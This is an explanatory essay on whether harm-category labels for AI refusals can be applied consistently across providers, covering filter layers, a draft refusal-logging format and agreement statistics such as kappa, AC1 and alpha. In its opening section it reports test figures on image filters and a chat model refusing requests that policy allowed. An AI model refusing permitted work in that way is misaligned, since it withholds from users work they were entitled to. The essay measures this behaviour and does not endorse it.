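# Can harm categories for AI refusals be applied consistently across providers and annotators?

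## What a refusal is and how it becomes a statistic

A refusal happens when an AI system declines, wholly or partly, to produce what a user asked for. The provider is the company that offers the system to the public and decides what it refuses. Providers often label a refusal with a harm category, such as "hate" or "sexual", for the kind of harm that a person or program judged the request to involve. A taxonomy is a list of these categories, with their definitions and the rules for choosing between them. Counting the labels over a month produces a statistic, say 40,000 refusals for hate content and 25,000 for non-consensual imagery.

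A regulator or researcher might compare two providers' figures to see which company receives more hateful requests or stops more of them. That comparison only works if both companies label in the same way, and their labeling may differ at several steps between the request and the published number.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a holiday photo of a woman, says she is a friend, and asks for a pin-up poster of her in swimwear, in the style of a living illustrator. The request is borderline because the friend may not have agreed to it, the poster may turn out sexual, and the illustrator may object to the imitation.

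OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the safeguards around one of its image generators, describes two filters that check the input before an image is generated. A language model first compares the request with company policy. A second model, trained to reason about those policies, then examines the text and any uploaded picture. If either finds a violation, generation doesn't start. A filter like this can assign a category during the check.

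The model itself may also refuse, in ordinary prose. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini's image generation treats this as a separate case. When a filter blocks the prompt or the image, the response includes a reason for the block, whereas a model that refuses usually replies in text that it can't generate unsafe images, and the response has the finish reason STOP, the same one used when an answer ends normally. Someone therefore has to read the model's own refusals and assign each a category, or they won't be counted.

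OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports a test built on thousands of adversarial conversations by outside testers. The filters alone refused about 6% of the requests that company policy allowed, and the filters and chat model together refused about 14%. A count of filter blocks would therefore have missed more than half of these mistaken refusals.

If the model goes ahead, an output filter inspects the finished picture and can block it even when the wording of the request is harmless. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted the error they received after requesting a picture of two women in leotards hosting a goth aerobics show. The prompt included the word "non-sexual". The error gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", so the label describes an image that the user never saw. According to the user, the same text went through in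 ChatGPT. This is weak evidence about how strict the filters are in each product, because it is one anecdote and the generator draws a different picture on every run.

The layers overlap, so where a refusal "happened" depends partly on how it is logged. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the company generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 of them broke policy. The image filter would have caught 598 of these and the prompt filter 529, including 60 that the image filter missed. Both filters therefore caught 469, and the image filter alone caught 129. The 658 images caught in total could be logged as 529 prompt blocks and 129 image blocks, or as 60 prompt blocks and 598 image blocks, depending on which filter is credited with the overlap.

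This matters because the layers don't always use the same categories. In Google Cloud's list, the codes for "Dangerous content", "Toxic", "Vulgar" and "Personal information" exist only for prompts, and the code for "People/Face" exists only for images. The pin-up request could therefore be labelled vulgar if the prompt filter stops it, but not if the image filter does.

The contents of a refusal's log entry depend on what engineers chose to pass along. Black Forest Labs, another maker of image generators, returns the status "Request Moderated" when its system flags the input and "Content Moderated" when it flags the output. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, Imagen returns the details of a filtered input in a set format if the developer has switched on one of two optional parameters. A business that builds on another company's model and keeps its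 own records could easily end up with a log of refusals that doesn't include their categories.

The annotator is whoever or whatever assigns the category. It can be the filter itself, a human who reviews the case later, or a model run over old logs. At present volumes, it will nearly always be a program. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If OpenAI refused one request for every hundred images created, it would have 40 million refusals a week to label.

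Last, somebody adds up the labels and publishes a figure. The figures by category in OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 are rates on a fixed set of prompts that the company wrote to provoke violations, and the company warns that they don't show how often such prompts arise in real use. For one of the two models in the card, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and 11.9% of the hate prompts. The block rate for hate was low because 87.7% of those prompts resulted in a safe picture instead of a block. An unsafe picture got through for 0.36% of the hate prompts and 0.52% of the sexual prompts, so the lower block rate doesn't show that the safeguards were laxer about hate.

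The pin-up poster might appear in that table under "Sexual" or under "Other", where OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", religious satire and attempts to trick the model. OpenAI also says that its automated policy labels may contain errors.

### One label or several

The poster fits at least three descriptions: sexual content, misuse of a real person's likeness, and imitation of an artist. The annotator has to pick one under single-label coding, but marks every category that applies under multi-label coding.

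The choice of coding rule alone can change the reported counts. Suppose three providers correctly label the same 100 refusals, of which 40 are only for sexual content, 30 are only for misuse of a real person's likeness, and 30 are for both. The first provider allows one label per refusal and gives "sexual" precedence, so it reports 70 sexual refusals and 30 for likeness. The second also allows one label but gives likeness precedence, so it reports 40 and 60. The third allows multiple labels and reports 70 and 60, which add up to 130.

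OpenAI's moderation models, which developers can use to check text and images, are an example of multi-label coding. According to OpenAI's guide, the classifier returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, and it can do this separately for the user's input and the model's output. The guide recommends using the category results for logging and audit trails, among other uses.

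Multi-label coding avoids an arbitrary choice of one category and keeps more information, so it is probably the better starting point for comparison. But OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the classifier, and warns developers that policies which rely on its scores may need recalibration. A provider's total for a category could therefore jump even if its users behaved exactly as before. The classifier can also flag a refusal because it discusses the harmful thing it declines to provide, so anyone who counts flagged outputs as harmful content will count some refusals too.

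### Reliability, validity and comparability

It helps to keep three properties of labels apart, because a provider can have two of them and still lack the remaining one.

Reliability is the degree to which annotators who judge the same items independently give the same labels. Take twenty refused requests, ten of them hateful. Two annotators each mark ten as hate. Each of them misses two hateful requests and wrongly marks two harmless ones, but they slip on different requests, so they disagree about eight of the twenty. Both nevertheless report the correct total. If they worked for two providers that had received the same twenty requests, the published figures would match, and nobody looking at the figures would suspect that the labels underneath were so shaky. (Each slip is of course a wrong label in its own right. The errors happen to cancel in the sum, and in real data they often won't.)

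Validity is the degree to which a label captures what it is meant to capture. OpenAI's moderation classifier supports its "hate" category for text only, and it gives an image sent without text a hate score of 0. A racist cartoon without words would score 0 every time, so agreement would be perfect even though the label failed to capture the hate in the image. Two providers that both relied on this classifier would have comparable figures, since the same gap would affect both.

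Two providers' figures are comparable if a difference between them reflects a difference in the world and not in labelling. Suppose users ask two providers for the same number of realistic, compromising fakes of film stars, and both refuse them all. One provider files these refusals under "Other", as OpenAI does in its tests. The other uses Google Cloud's codes, which include one for photorealistic representations of a celebrity. Each applies its own taxonomy consistently and correctly. But Google Cloud's list also has an "Other" category, for miscellaneous safety issues, so a reader who compared the two "Other" totals would find a large difference even though both providers refused the same number of these requests.

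Statistics on agreement between annotators are evidence about reliability, but they aren't enough by themselves to settle the other two questions. A provider whose own annotators agree very closely may still publish figures that shouldn't be compared with anyone else's.

### A draft format for recording refusals

Some of this confusion might go away if providers kept their records in a common form. Tokachi Kamimura of the VeritasChain Standards Organization, in Japan, proposes one in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (2026). Kamimura complains that a refusal leaves nothing an outsider could check. The paper's motivating case is the Grok images of January 2026, when the provider maintained that its moderation was working.

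The proposal has little official standing. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted it, and its intended status is only "informational". Version 03 dates from August 2026. Version 04, which has the same fields and categories, replaced it on 24 October and will expire in April 2027. Kamimura knows of no implementation by anyone else. The draft builds on a more settled architecture, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which the IETF published in June 2026. In SCITT, a party signs a statement, registers it in an append-only log and gets back a receipt.

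Kamimura defines four types of event. An ATTEMPT records that a request arrived, and the system must create it before any safety check begins. A DENY records a refusal, a GENERATE records that the system produced the content, and an ERROR records a technical failure. Every logged ATTEMPT must have exactly one of these three outcomes, so that the counts satisfy

ATTEMPT = DENY + GENERATE + ERROR.

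If a provider has logged 1,000 attempts, 890 generations, 20 errors and 80 refusals, an auditor can see that ten attempts lack an outcome and ask about them. This check misses requests that never entered the log. It also misses attempts that someone deleted together with their outcomes, because the totals still match. In version 03, Kamimura wrote that creating the ATTEMPT first "prevents" selective logging. Version 04 claims only that gaps among the registered attempts become detectable.

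The check also can't detect an event logged as the wrong type. The aerobics refusal reached the forum user as "HTTP 400 Bad Request", and a code further down showed that moderation was the cause. Logging software that read only the first line would record it as an ERROR, and the equation would still hold. There is also no type for a partial outcome, so if a user asks for six pictures and gets four because a filter removed two, the provider has to choose between GENERATE and DENY.

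As for the harm category, it is one optional field in the DENY record. Kamimura supplies eleven example values in an appendix, each with a description of two to four words. The entry for HATE_CONTENT, for example, reads "Discriminatory content". In paraphrase, the whole list is:

| Category | Description, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| CSAM_RISK | Material that shows the sexual abuse of children |
| NCII_RISK | Intimate pictures without consent |
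| MINOR_SEXUALIZATION | Presenting minors in a sexual way |
| REAL_PERSON_DEEPFAKE | Lifelike depiction without permission |
| VIOLENCE_EXTREME | Violence in graphic form |
| HATE_CONTENT | Content that discriminates |
| TERRORIST_CONTENT | Material to do with terrorism |
| SELF_HARM_PROMOTION | Encouraging people to harm themselves |
| COPYRIGHT_VIOLATION | Obvious breach of intellectual property |
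| COPYRIGHT_STYLE_MIMICRY | Imitating an artist's style |
| OTHER | Any other breach of policy |

The draft defines each category only with a short description. An annotator could defend labelling the pin-up poster NCII_RISK, REAL_PERSON_DEEPFAKE or COPYRIGHT_STYLE_MIMICRY, but the field takes a single value and the draft has no rule for choosing among them. It also has no rule for separating CSAM_RISK from MINOR_SEXUALIZATION. Ordinary sexual content involving fictional adults has no category, so the aerobics refusal, which OpenAI's filter labelled "sexual", would presumably become OTHER. A provider may also ignore the list altogether, because the values are "deployment-specific". Without rules for choosing between categories, the list is hardly a taxonomy yet by the definition above.

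Kamimura states that the draft does not define classification criteria. It is meant to let outsiders verify that a provider logged a refusal and when, not that the refusal was correct. Kamimura leaves open whether a later version should set up an official registry of category values. But a registry would standardise only the names, and two providers could still write HATE_CONTENT in the same field and mean different things by it. Agreed definitions would have to come from somewhere else, as they did for online platforms with the European Union's reporting templates.

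The draft's privacy protection creates a harder problem. The log must not contain the prompt, so it holds a hash instead, which is a fixed-length string computed from the text. Anyone who already has the exact text can compute the hash again and confirm a match, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. If the log covers uploaded pictures, it hashes them too. This precaution is reasonable, because a plain-text log of refused requests would be a collection of harmful material and users' secrets.

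It also means that a second annotator can't recode a refusal from the log. In the entry for the pin-up poster, an auditor would see a time, a hash, perhaps the value NCII_RISK and perhaps a confidence score. There is an optional field for a human-readable reason, but it should not quote the prompt, and the draft's example is "Content policy violation detected". To test reliability, at least two annotators have to judge the same item, and the log doesn't contain it. The provider would have to keep the prompts somewhere else and hand them over. The auditor could then use the hash to confirm that these are the prompts the system received.

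Refusals by an output filter are even harder to check. The draft includes an optional hash of the image in a GENERATE record but no equivalent in a DENY record. When a filter blocks a finished image, there is therefore no standard trace of what the annotator judged, and even the user who wrote the prompt could not reconstruct it. For refusals at the prompt stage, auditors can get around the problem by submitting their own prompts. They then have the text, so they can compute the hashes and look up which category, if any, the provider assigned to each prompt.

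## How agreement between annotators is measured

Suppose a provider gives 1,000 of its refused prompts to two annotators, A and B, who separately decide whether each one is hate content. They agree that 40 prompts are hate content and that 920 are not. Of the other 40, A alone labels 20 as hate content and B alone labels the other 20.

| | B: hate | B: not hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hate | 40 | 20 | 60 |
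| A: not hate | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The annotators agree on 960 of the 1,000 prompts, or 96%, but most of that agreement would have happened by chance. If two people each labeled a random 6% of the prompts "hate" without reading them, both would choose "hate" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the prompts and "not hate" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36%. They would therefore agree on 88.72% of the prompts.

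### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic in 1960 that subtracts this chance agreement. Write Aₒ for the observed agreement and Aₑ for the agreement expected by chance. Then 1 − Aₑ is the most that annotators could achieve beyond chance, Aₒ − Aₑ is what they did achieve, and kappa is the ratio of the two:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

In a two-by-two table, let a be the number of items that both annotators label as hate, b the number that only A labels, c the number that only B labels, d the number that neither labels, and N the total. Then

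Aₒ = (a + d) / N

Aₑ = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / N²

The formula for Aₑ multiplies A's rate of using each label by B's rate, which is correct if A and B label independently of each other and of the prompts' content. For the batch above, kappa is (0.96 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0728 / 0.1128, or about 0.65.

Random labelling would have produced about 113 disagreements in 1,000 prompts. The annotators had 40, which is about 65% fewer and gives a kappa of about 0.65. Kappa is 1 if annotators agree on everything, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

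### Rare categories and the prevalence problem

In a second batch of 1,000 prompts, hate is common. Both annotators label 480 prompts as hate, each labels another 20 that the other does not, and neither labels the remaining 480. The 40 disagreements still give 96% agreement, but random labelling would now produce 500 disagreements, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.92.

So kappa is 0.65 when hate is rare and 0.92 when it is common, even though raw agreement is the same. This is the prevalence problem, which Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to in 1990. Statisticians often call it a paradox, as in the title *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa*.

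Kappa can be zero even when annotators agree on nearly every item. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) tracks AI harms through social media commentary. Pairs of annotators checked samples from each stage of the process and judged nearly all of the items correct, yet kappa fell as low as 0.000 where one annotator gave every item the same answer. That result is unavoidable because kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If A approves 95% of the items and B approves all of them, observed agreement is 95%, and chance agreement is also 95% (0.95 × 1). The researchers also reported raw agreement and a third statistic, AC1, and concluded from those two that their annotators were reliable. They may have been, but an annotator who approves everything hasn't demonstrated an ability to spot errors.

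Researchers disagree about whether kappa is at fault in such cases. Artstein and Poesio defend the low values in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of these measures. They show that when a category is rare and disagreements are few, kappa is close to the share of items one annotator puts in the rare category that the other also puts there. In the first batch that share is 40 out of 60, or 0.67, close to the kappa of 0.65. In their view, reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and agreement on the rare cases is what shows this, because when nearly everything belongs to one category, annotators can agree nearly all the time without distinguishing between categories.

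Kappa seems unfair to annotators because it can give equally accurate people a lower score when a category is rare. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) analyses annotators whose sensitivity equals their specificity, which means that they are right equally often about members of a category and about non-members. If their correct answers are also independent, prevalence affects kappa but not raw agreement. By Gwet's formulas, two annotators who are right 98% of the time about both kinds of prompt agree on about 96% of prompts whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.92 if half of the prompts are hateful and 0.64 if only 4% are. These figures match the two batches above almost exactly.

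Of 1,000 prompts, 40 (4%) are hateful. Each annotator catches about 39 of those and wrongly labels about 19 of the other 960 (2%) as hateful. The annotator therefore applies the "hate" label to about 58 prompts, and a third of those labels are wrong. Statisticians can correct the inflated total if they know the error rates. In the balanced batch, the annotators are just as accurate, but only one "hate" label in fifty is wrong.

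Kappa seems to me the better measure for refusal statistics, because providers publish the number of items under the rare label.

### What "chance" should mean

The disagreement is over how to estimate chance agreement. In kappa, it is the agreement expected if annotators labeled every item at random, using each label as often as the real annotators did. Gwet objects that real annotators know where most items belong and guess at only some of them, so an agreement is due to chance only if at least one of the two annotators was guessing.

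The number of guesses is unknown, so Gwet approximates it. Let p be the average share of items that the two annotators label as hate. The estimated share of items on which somebody guessed is 4p(1 − p), the variance of the labels divided by the largest value it could have. A guess between two categories produces agreement half the time, so chance agreement is

Aₑ = ½ × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

Gwet puts this value into the same formula as before and calls the result AC1. In the first batch, p is 0.06, chance agreement is 0.1128, and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128), or about 0.95. For K categories, chance agreement is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ) over all categories, divided by K − 1. It never exceeds 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, so it stays well below a high observed agreement, whereas kappa's chance agreement can come close to it.

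But the approximation behaves oddly in the balanced batch, where p is 0.5. 4p(1 − p) then equals 1, so the formula treats every prompt as one that somebody guessed on, although the annotators agreed on 96% of them. AC1 is 0.92, the same as kappa and lower than in the batch where hate was rare.

Gwet illustrates the paradox with two raters who classify 125 people as having a trait or not. They agree that 118 have it, disagree on the other seven, and never agree that someone lacks it. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests. AC1 is 0.94. By Artstein and Poesio's reasoning, however, the low score is appropriate because the raters never agreed on the rare category. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Kraemer and colleagues argued similarly in 2002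 that high reliability is hard to achieve by any measure when the people or items being judged are nearly all alike.

Researchers haven't settled whether to use kappa or AC1 when categories are very uneven. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide for language researchers, notes that some recent studies with such categories report both. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's warning that AC1 can't simply replace kappa, because it changes the underlying model and so estimates something different. Publishing the whole table is probably safest, since anyone can then compute either measure.

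Researchers also disagree about whose labelling rates should define chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rates, while Scott's pi, which William Scott proposed in 1955, pools the annotators and uses a single set of rates. In both batches above, the annotators used "hate" equally often, so pi and kappa are equal. Suppose instead that B labels 40 prompts as hate, and A labels those same 40 plus 40 more. Agreement is still 96% and pi is still 0.645, but kappa rises slightly to 0.648.

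Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to kappa because systematic disagreement, which is evidence of unreliability, can raise the score. Artstein and Poesio answer that kappa then measures something else of value. For example, if an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both say "buy", their agreement is worth more than agreement between two optimists. But Artstein and Poesio also recommend a pooled measure for reliability, meaning whether other annotators could reproduce the labels, and they find that the two kinds of measure usually give similar scores.

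Both statistics barely change, even though A now reports 80 hate refusals and B reports 40, whereas each reported 60 in the original batch. This is the more worrying result for anyone comparing published totals. An agreement coefficient near 0.65 can occur when the totals are identical or when one is double the other, so reports should always include the totals with it.

### Many annotators and missing labels

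With more than two annotators, there will be items on which some agree and others don't. Joseph Fleiss proposed a solution in 1971, which is to count pairs. If two out of three annotators call a refusal hate and the third calls it violence, one pair out of three agrees, and the item scores 1/3. Let n be the number of items, r the number of annotators per item, and rᵢₖ the number of annotators who put item i in category k. Fleiss' kappa uses the same ratio as Cohen's, with

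Aₒ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ(rᵢₖ − 1) / [r(r − 1)]

Aₑ = Σₖ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of all labels that went to category k.

Suppose three annotators judge 100 refusals. Six refusals get the label "hate" from all three annotators, 4 from two, 5 from one, and 85 from none. The 91 unanimous items score 1, and the 9 split items score 1/3 because one of the three annotator pairs agrees, so observed agreement (Aₒ) is 0.94. "Hate" makes up 31 of the 300 labels, so the agreement expected by chance (Aₑ) is 0.103² + 0.897², or about 0.815, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.68.

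Fleiss called his statistic kappa, but it extends Scott's pi because it pools the annotators' rates. Artstein and Poesio trace a good deal of later confusion to that name. Two companies could both report "kappa" and mean different calculations.

Fleiss' formula also needs the same number of labels for every item, which is awkward for refusals. Annotators fall ill, skip distressing material or see only part of the pile. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, devised a coefficient called alpha that copes with gaps. It works with disagreement in place of agreement:

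α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ = (1/n) Σᵤ dᵤ / (mᵤ − 1)

Dₑ = (n² − Σₖ nₖ²) / [n(n − 1)]

Here mᵤ is the number of labels on item u, and dᵤ is the number of pairs of differing labels on that item, counting each pair in both orders. Items with only one label are excluded because they have no pairs of labels to compare. The total number of remaining labels is n, and nₖ of them are in category k.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with four annotators, twelve items and five categories. Seven of the 48 possible labels are missing, and one item has only one label, which can't be compared with another, so 40 labels are used. Annotators disagree on three items. Two of these split three to one, so each has 6 differing ordered pairs and contributes 6/3 = 2. On the third, all four annotators chose different categories, which makes 12 pairs and contributes 12/3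 = 4. The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is therefore 8/40 = 0.2. The five categories received 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3 labels, so the expected disagreement, Dₑ, is (1,600 − 384) / (40 × 39), or about 0.78, and alpha is 0.743. If no labels are missing and the sample is large, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are practically the same.

Alpha can also be weighted so that some disagreements count more than others. This is useful but slightly risky, because the score depends on the weighting. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-step scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha is 0.48 if all disagreements count equally and 0.76 if smaller disagreements count less.

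Harm categories have no natural order, but a provider could still count confusion between two categories about minors as half a disagreement. This would probably raise its alpha even if no labels changed. Multi-label coding raises the same problem, since someone has to decide how far the set "sexual, likeness" is from "sexual" alone. Artstein and Poesio warn that equally defensible distances between sets give different alphas for the same data. Agreement figures for multi-label coding can't be compared unless the distance rule is reported with them.

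### A weak category behind a good overall figure

So far the question has mostly been whether a prompt is hate. A provider with a longer list of categories may report one agreement coefficient for the whole list, which can hide large differences in agreement between categories. In the following invented example, two annotators sort 1,000 refusals into three categories.

| | B: sexual | B: hate | B: style mimicry | Total |
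|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sexual | 575 | 10 | 15 | 600 |
| A: hate | 10 | 325 | 15 | 350 |
| A: style mimicry | 15 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 600 | 350 | 50 | 1,000 |

The two annotators agree on 575 + 325 + 20 = 920 of the 1,000 refusals, so observed agreement is 0.92. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.35² + 0.05² = 0.485. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.485) / (1 − 0.485), or 0.84, which most people would call very good.

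Agreement on a single category is measured by collapsing the table into "this category" and "everything else" and computing kappa again. Kappa is 0.90 for sexual content and 0.89 for hate, but only 0.37 for style mimicry. Of the 50 refusals that A labels as style mimicry, B gives 20 the same label.

The overall kappa is a weighted average of the three category kappas, with weights that depend on how common each category is. Style mimicry has about 9% of the weight in this table, so if its kappa fell to zero and the others did not change, the overall kappa would still be about 0.81. A provider that wants readers to trust its count for a small category has to report agreement for that category.

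### Where the thresholds come from

The best-known labels for judging whether a kappa value is good enough come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). A kappa below zero is rated "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch gave no derivation for their divisions of the kappa scale, which they called "clearly arbitrary" and offered as benchmarks for discussing one example. In it, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The two agreed on the class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. The kappas are about 0.21 and 0.30, which the scale labels "fair" even though the neurologists disagreed about more than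 half of the patients. Of the 149 Winnipeg patients, the Winnipeg neurologist classed 84 as certain cases and the New Orleans neurologist classed 44.

The other common thresholds, 0.667 and 0.80, come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. In 1996 Jean Carletta introduced them to computational linguistics as a short rule that agreement above 0.8 is good reliability and agreement between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff's original remarks about the lower limit were much more cautious, and that Krippendorff later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". They write that their field had still not settled on an adequate level after a decade of experience, and they describe the choice as "little more than a black art". Psychiatrists have also long disagreed about how high a kappa a diagnosis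 needs.

How the agreement in the first batch of refusals is rated depends on both the statistic and the scale. Its kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but just below Krippendorff's lower limit, while its AC1 of 0.95 would meet every threshold. The choice of statistic also changes the rating in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians who assessed patients for schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which are "moderate" and "substantial" respectively on the Landis and Koch scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply that scale to AC1, because the values of the two statistics can't be compared.

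Comparing an agreement score with a threshold also requires a margin of error. For the first batch, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.75. The interval is this wide, despite the 1,000 prompts judged, because so few of them were candidates for the label. Hayes and Krippendorff suggest resampling the data many times to estimate the probability that the true alpha is below the required minimum. For their newspaper ratings, which had an alpha of 0.76, that probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and about 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

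Rare categories need large samples. Krippendorff's advice, as Artstein and Poesio summarise it, is that each category should occur often enough to yield at least five chance agreements. Two annotators who each use a label for 6% of items will agree on it by chance in 0.36% of them, so on a simple reading they need about 1,400 items. For a label they each use 1% of the time, they need 50,000. A provider could reduce the number of items needed by adding extra hateful prompts to the sample. But the label would then be more common than in ordinary traffic, so a kappa of 0.92 from that sample is weak evidence of how consistently annotators would label ordinary traffic.

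### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Annotators can reach a kappa of 1 by making the same mistake, just as the classifier that gives every wordless racist cartoon a hate score of 0 is consistently wrong. Suppose two annotators follow the rule that a prompt is hateful if it contains a slur. Of 1,000 refused prompts, 100 contain one, and both annotators label those 100 as hateful. But 60 of them are from people quoting abuse they have received, and another 20 prompts are hateful without containing a slur. The annotators agree perfectly, but 60 of their 100 hateful labels are wrong, and they miss 20 of the 60 prompts that are hateful. A crude rule is often easier to apply consistently than a good one, so a provider that tries only to raise its kappa may end up with worse labels.

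Krippendorff distinguishes stability, replicability and accuracy, which people tend to confuse. Stability means that an annotator gives the same answers when repeating the task later. Replicability is reliability, as defined earlier, when annotators work from the same written instructions. Accuracy means that the answers match a trusted standard. Krippendorff recommends testing replicability because such standards rarely exist.

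The distinction matters for automated annotators. If one model produced all ten judgements behind each grade in OpenAI's image-filter test, their agreement is evidence of stability, and any blind spot in the model will affect all ten.

Human annotators can also agree because they share rules that aren't in the written instructions. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a text-analysis program, lists practices that produce deceptively high figures: choosing annotators from among close acquaintances or people with a stake in the result, training them thoroughly without writing the training down, and letting them discuss how to read the instructions. Artstein and Poesio add using long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know what the research is for. In all of these cases, an outsider who has only the written instructions lacks the shared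 rules and will label differently.

A moderation team at a single company fits this description fairly well. For example, one provider's annotators might have learned in meetings to treat ethnic jokes as hate, while another's learned to let them pass, with neither company writing its rule down. Kappa could be close to 1 within each team, so neither company could discover the difference from its own figures. If both teams labelled the same 1,000 refusals, one might label 80 as hate and the other 40, giving a kappa of about 0.65, as in the lopsided batch above.

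Hayes and Krippendorff want the annotators in a reliability test to be the kind of people who can be found elsewhere, and the items to be a random sample of the data in question. Annotators often settle their differences by discussion, which may well improve the final labels, but agreement measured afterward is not evidence that the labeling can be replicated. *Move Fast and Mend Things* measured agreement before discussion.

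## Whether a request was refused, and why

Coding a refusal means judging whether the system refused and why. Suppose the user who asked for the pin-up poster gets a picture of an empty beach and the message "I can't make that one, but here's something in the same spirit." Most people would probably call this a refusal, even though the user got a poster. The reason is harder to code because the message doesn't give one.

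Mistakes about the act change a provider's total number of refusals, while mistakes about the reason move refusals from one category to another.

### Perfect agreement on a hundred replies

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report perfect agreement on both how far each reply complied and the reason for any non-compliance. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and coded the 3,200 results. A reply counts as full compliance if it delivers what the user asked for, partial compliance if it delivers a recognisable part, and non-compliance if it delivers none of it. Each non-compliant reply is also coded by its rationale, which can be ethics (the request is harmful, improper or illegal), policy (the model's own rules forbid it), capacity (the model isn't able to do it) or "bare" (no reason given).

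Two authors independently labelled 100 replies. They agreed on the act for all 100 and on the rationale for all 77 that they both called non-compliant, so kappa was 1.00 for both labels.

There were no disagreements in 100 replies, so the true rate of disagreement is probably below about 3%. But some labels were rare. In the full set, about 4% of results were partial compliance, and among the non-compliant replies 6% cited policy and 1% cited capacity. If the sample was similar, the annotators saw only about four cases of partial compliance, five of policy and perhaps one of capacity. Their agreement is mostly evidence that they could recognise clear refusals, moral objections and replies without a reason.

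The two annotators had also worked together unusually closely. Before the test, they coded three pilot rounds of 20 to 25 replies, discussing their disagreements and revising the codebook each time. This is a sensible way to write a codebook, but Krippendorff's warning about shared, unwritten rules applies to it.

If a reply gives several reasons, the codebook's tie-breaking rule is to pick the one closest to the phrase that declines the request. In the reply "My guidelines forbid this, and it would humiliate her, so I can't make it," the closest reason is the humiliation, so the label is ethics. If the two reasons were swapped, the label would be policy. Annotators can follow this rule very consistently, but it's doubtful that the order of two clauses reveals the main reason for a refusal.

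The labelling procedure can also produce perfect agreement. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, reports that annotators agreed perfectly about refusals for every model and language. It attributes this to its method, in which software flagged the refusals and people then verified them. Two people checking the same suggested answer are more likely to agree than two people labelling from scratch.

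### Sixteen reasons and four annotators

An earlier study, *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), found much less agreement about the reasons for refusals. Four annotators independently labelled the same 501 refusals, drawn from public datasets used to train language models. They could give each refusal as many of the 16 categories as they liked. Some categories cover things a model should not do, such as breaking the law, violating privacy or producing sexual content. Others cover things it cannot do because it lacks a skill, information or a type of output such as images.

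All four annotators chose the same category in only 27% of cases. In 10.2% of cases, they used four or more distinct categories between them. Pairwise alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.59.

The 27% figure understates agreement because it excludes any refusal to which even one annotator added a second label. For more than 70% of the refusals, at least three of the four annotators had a category in common. They often agreed on a main reason but differed over which others to mark.

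The sample was also deliberately difficult. The researchers mapped the refusals by similarity of meaning and drew from every part of the map, so unusual cases were overrepresented. They expect ordinary refusals to be less ambiguous, and they also blame the poor quality of the public data.

The biggest difference between the two studies is probably in their categories. von Recum and colleagues considered a category for ethical considerations but left it out because it overlapped too much with the others. In the study by Li and colleagues, ethics accounts for 70% of the non-compliant replies. Two annotators who disagree about whether a request was illegal or merely obscene would both code the refusal as ethics, so their disagreement would not lower the kappa of 1.00. But a provider that publishes refusals by harm category has to make that distinction.

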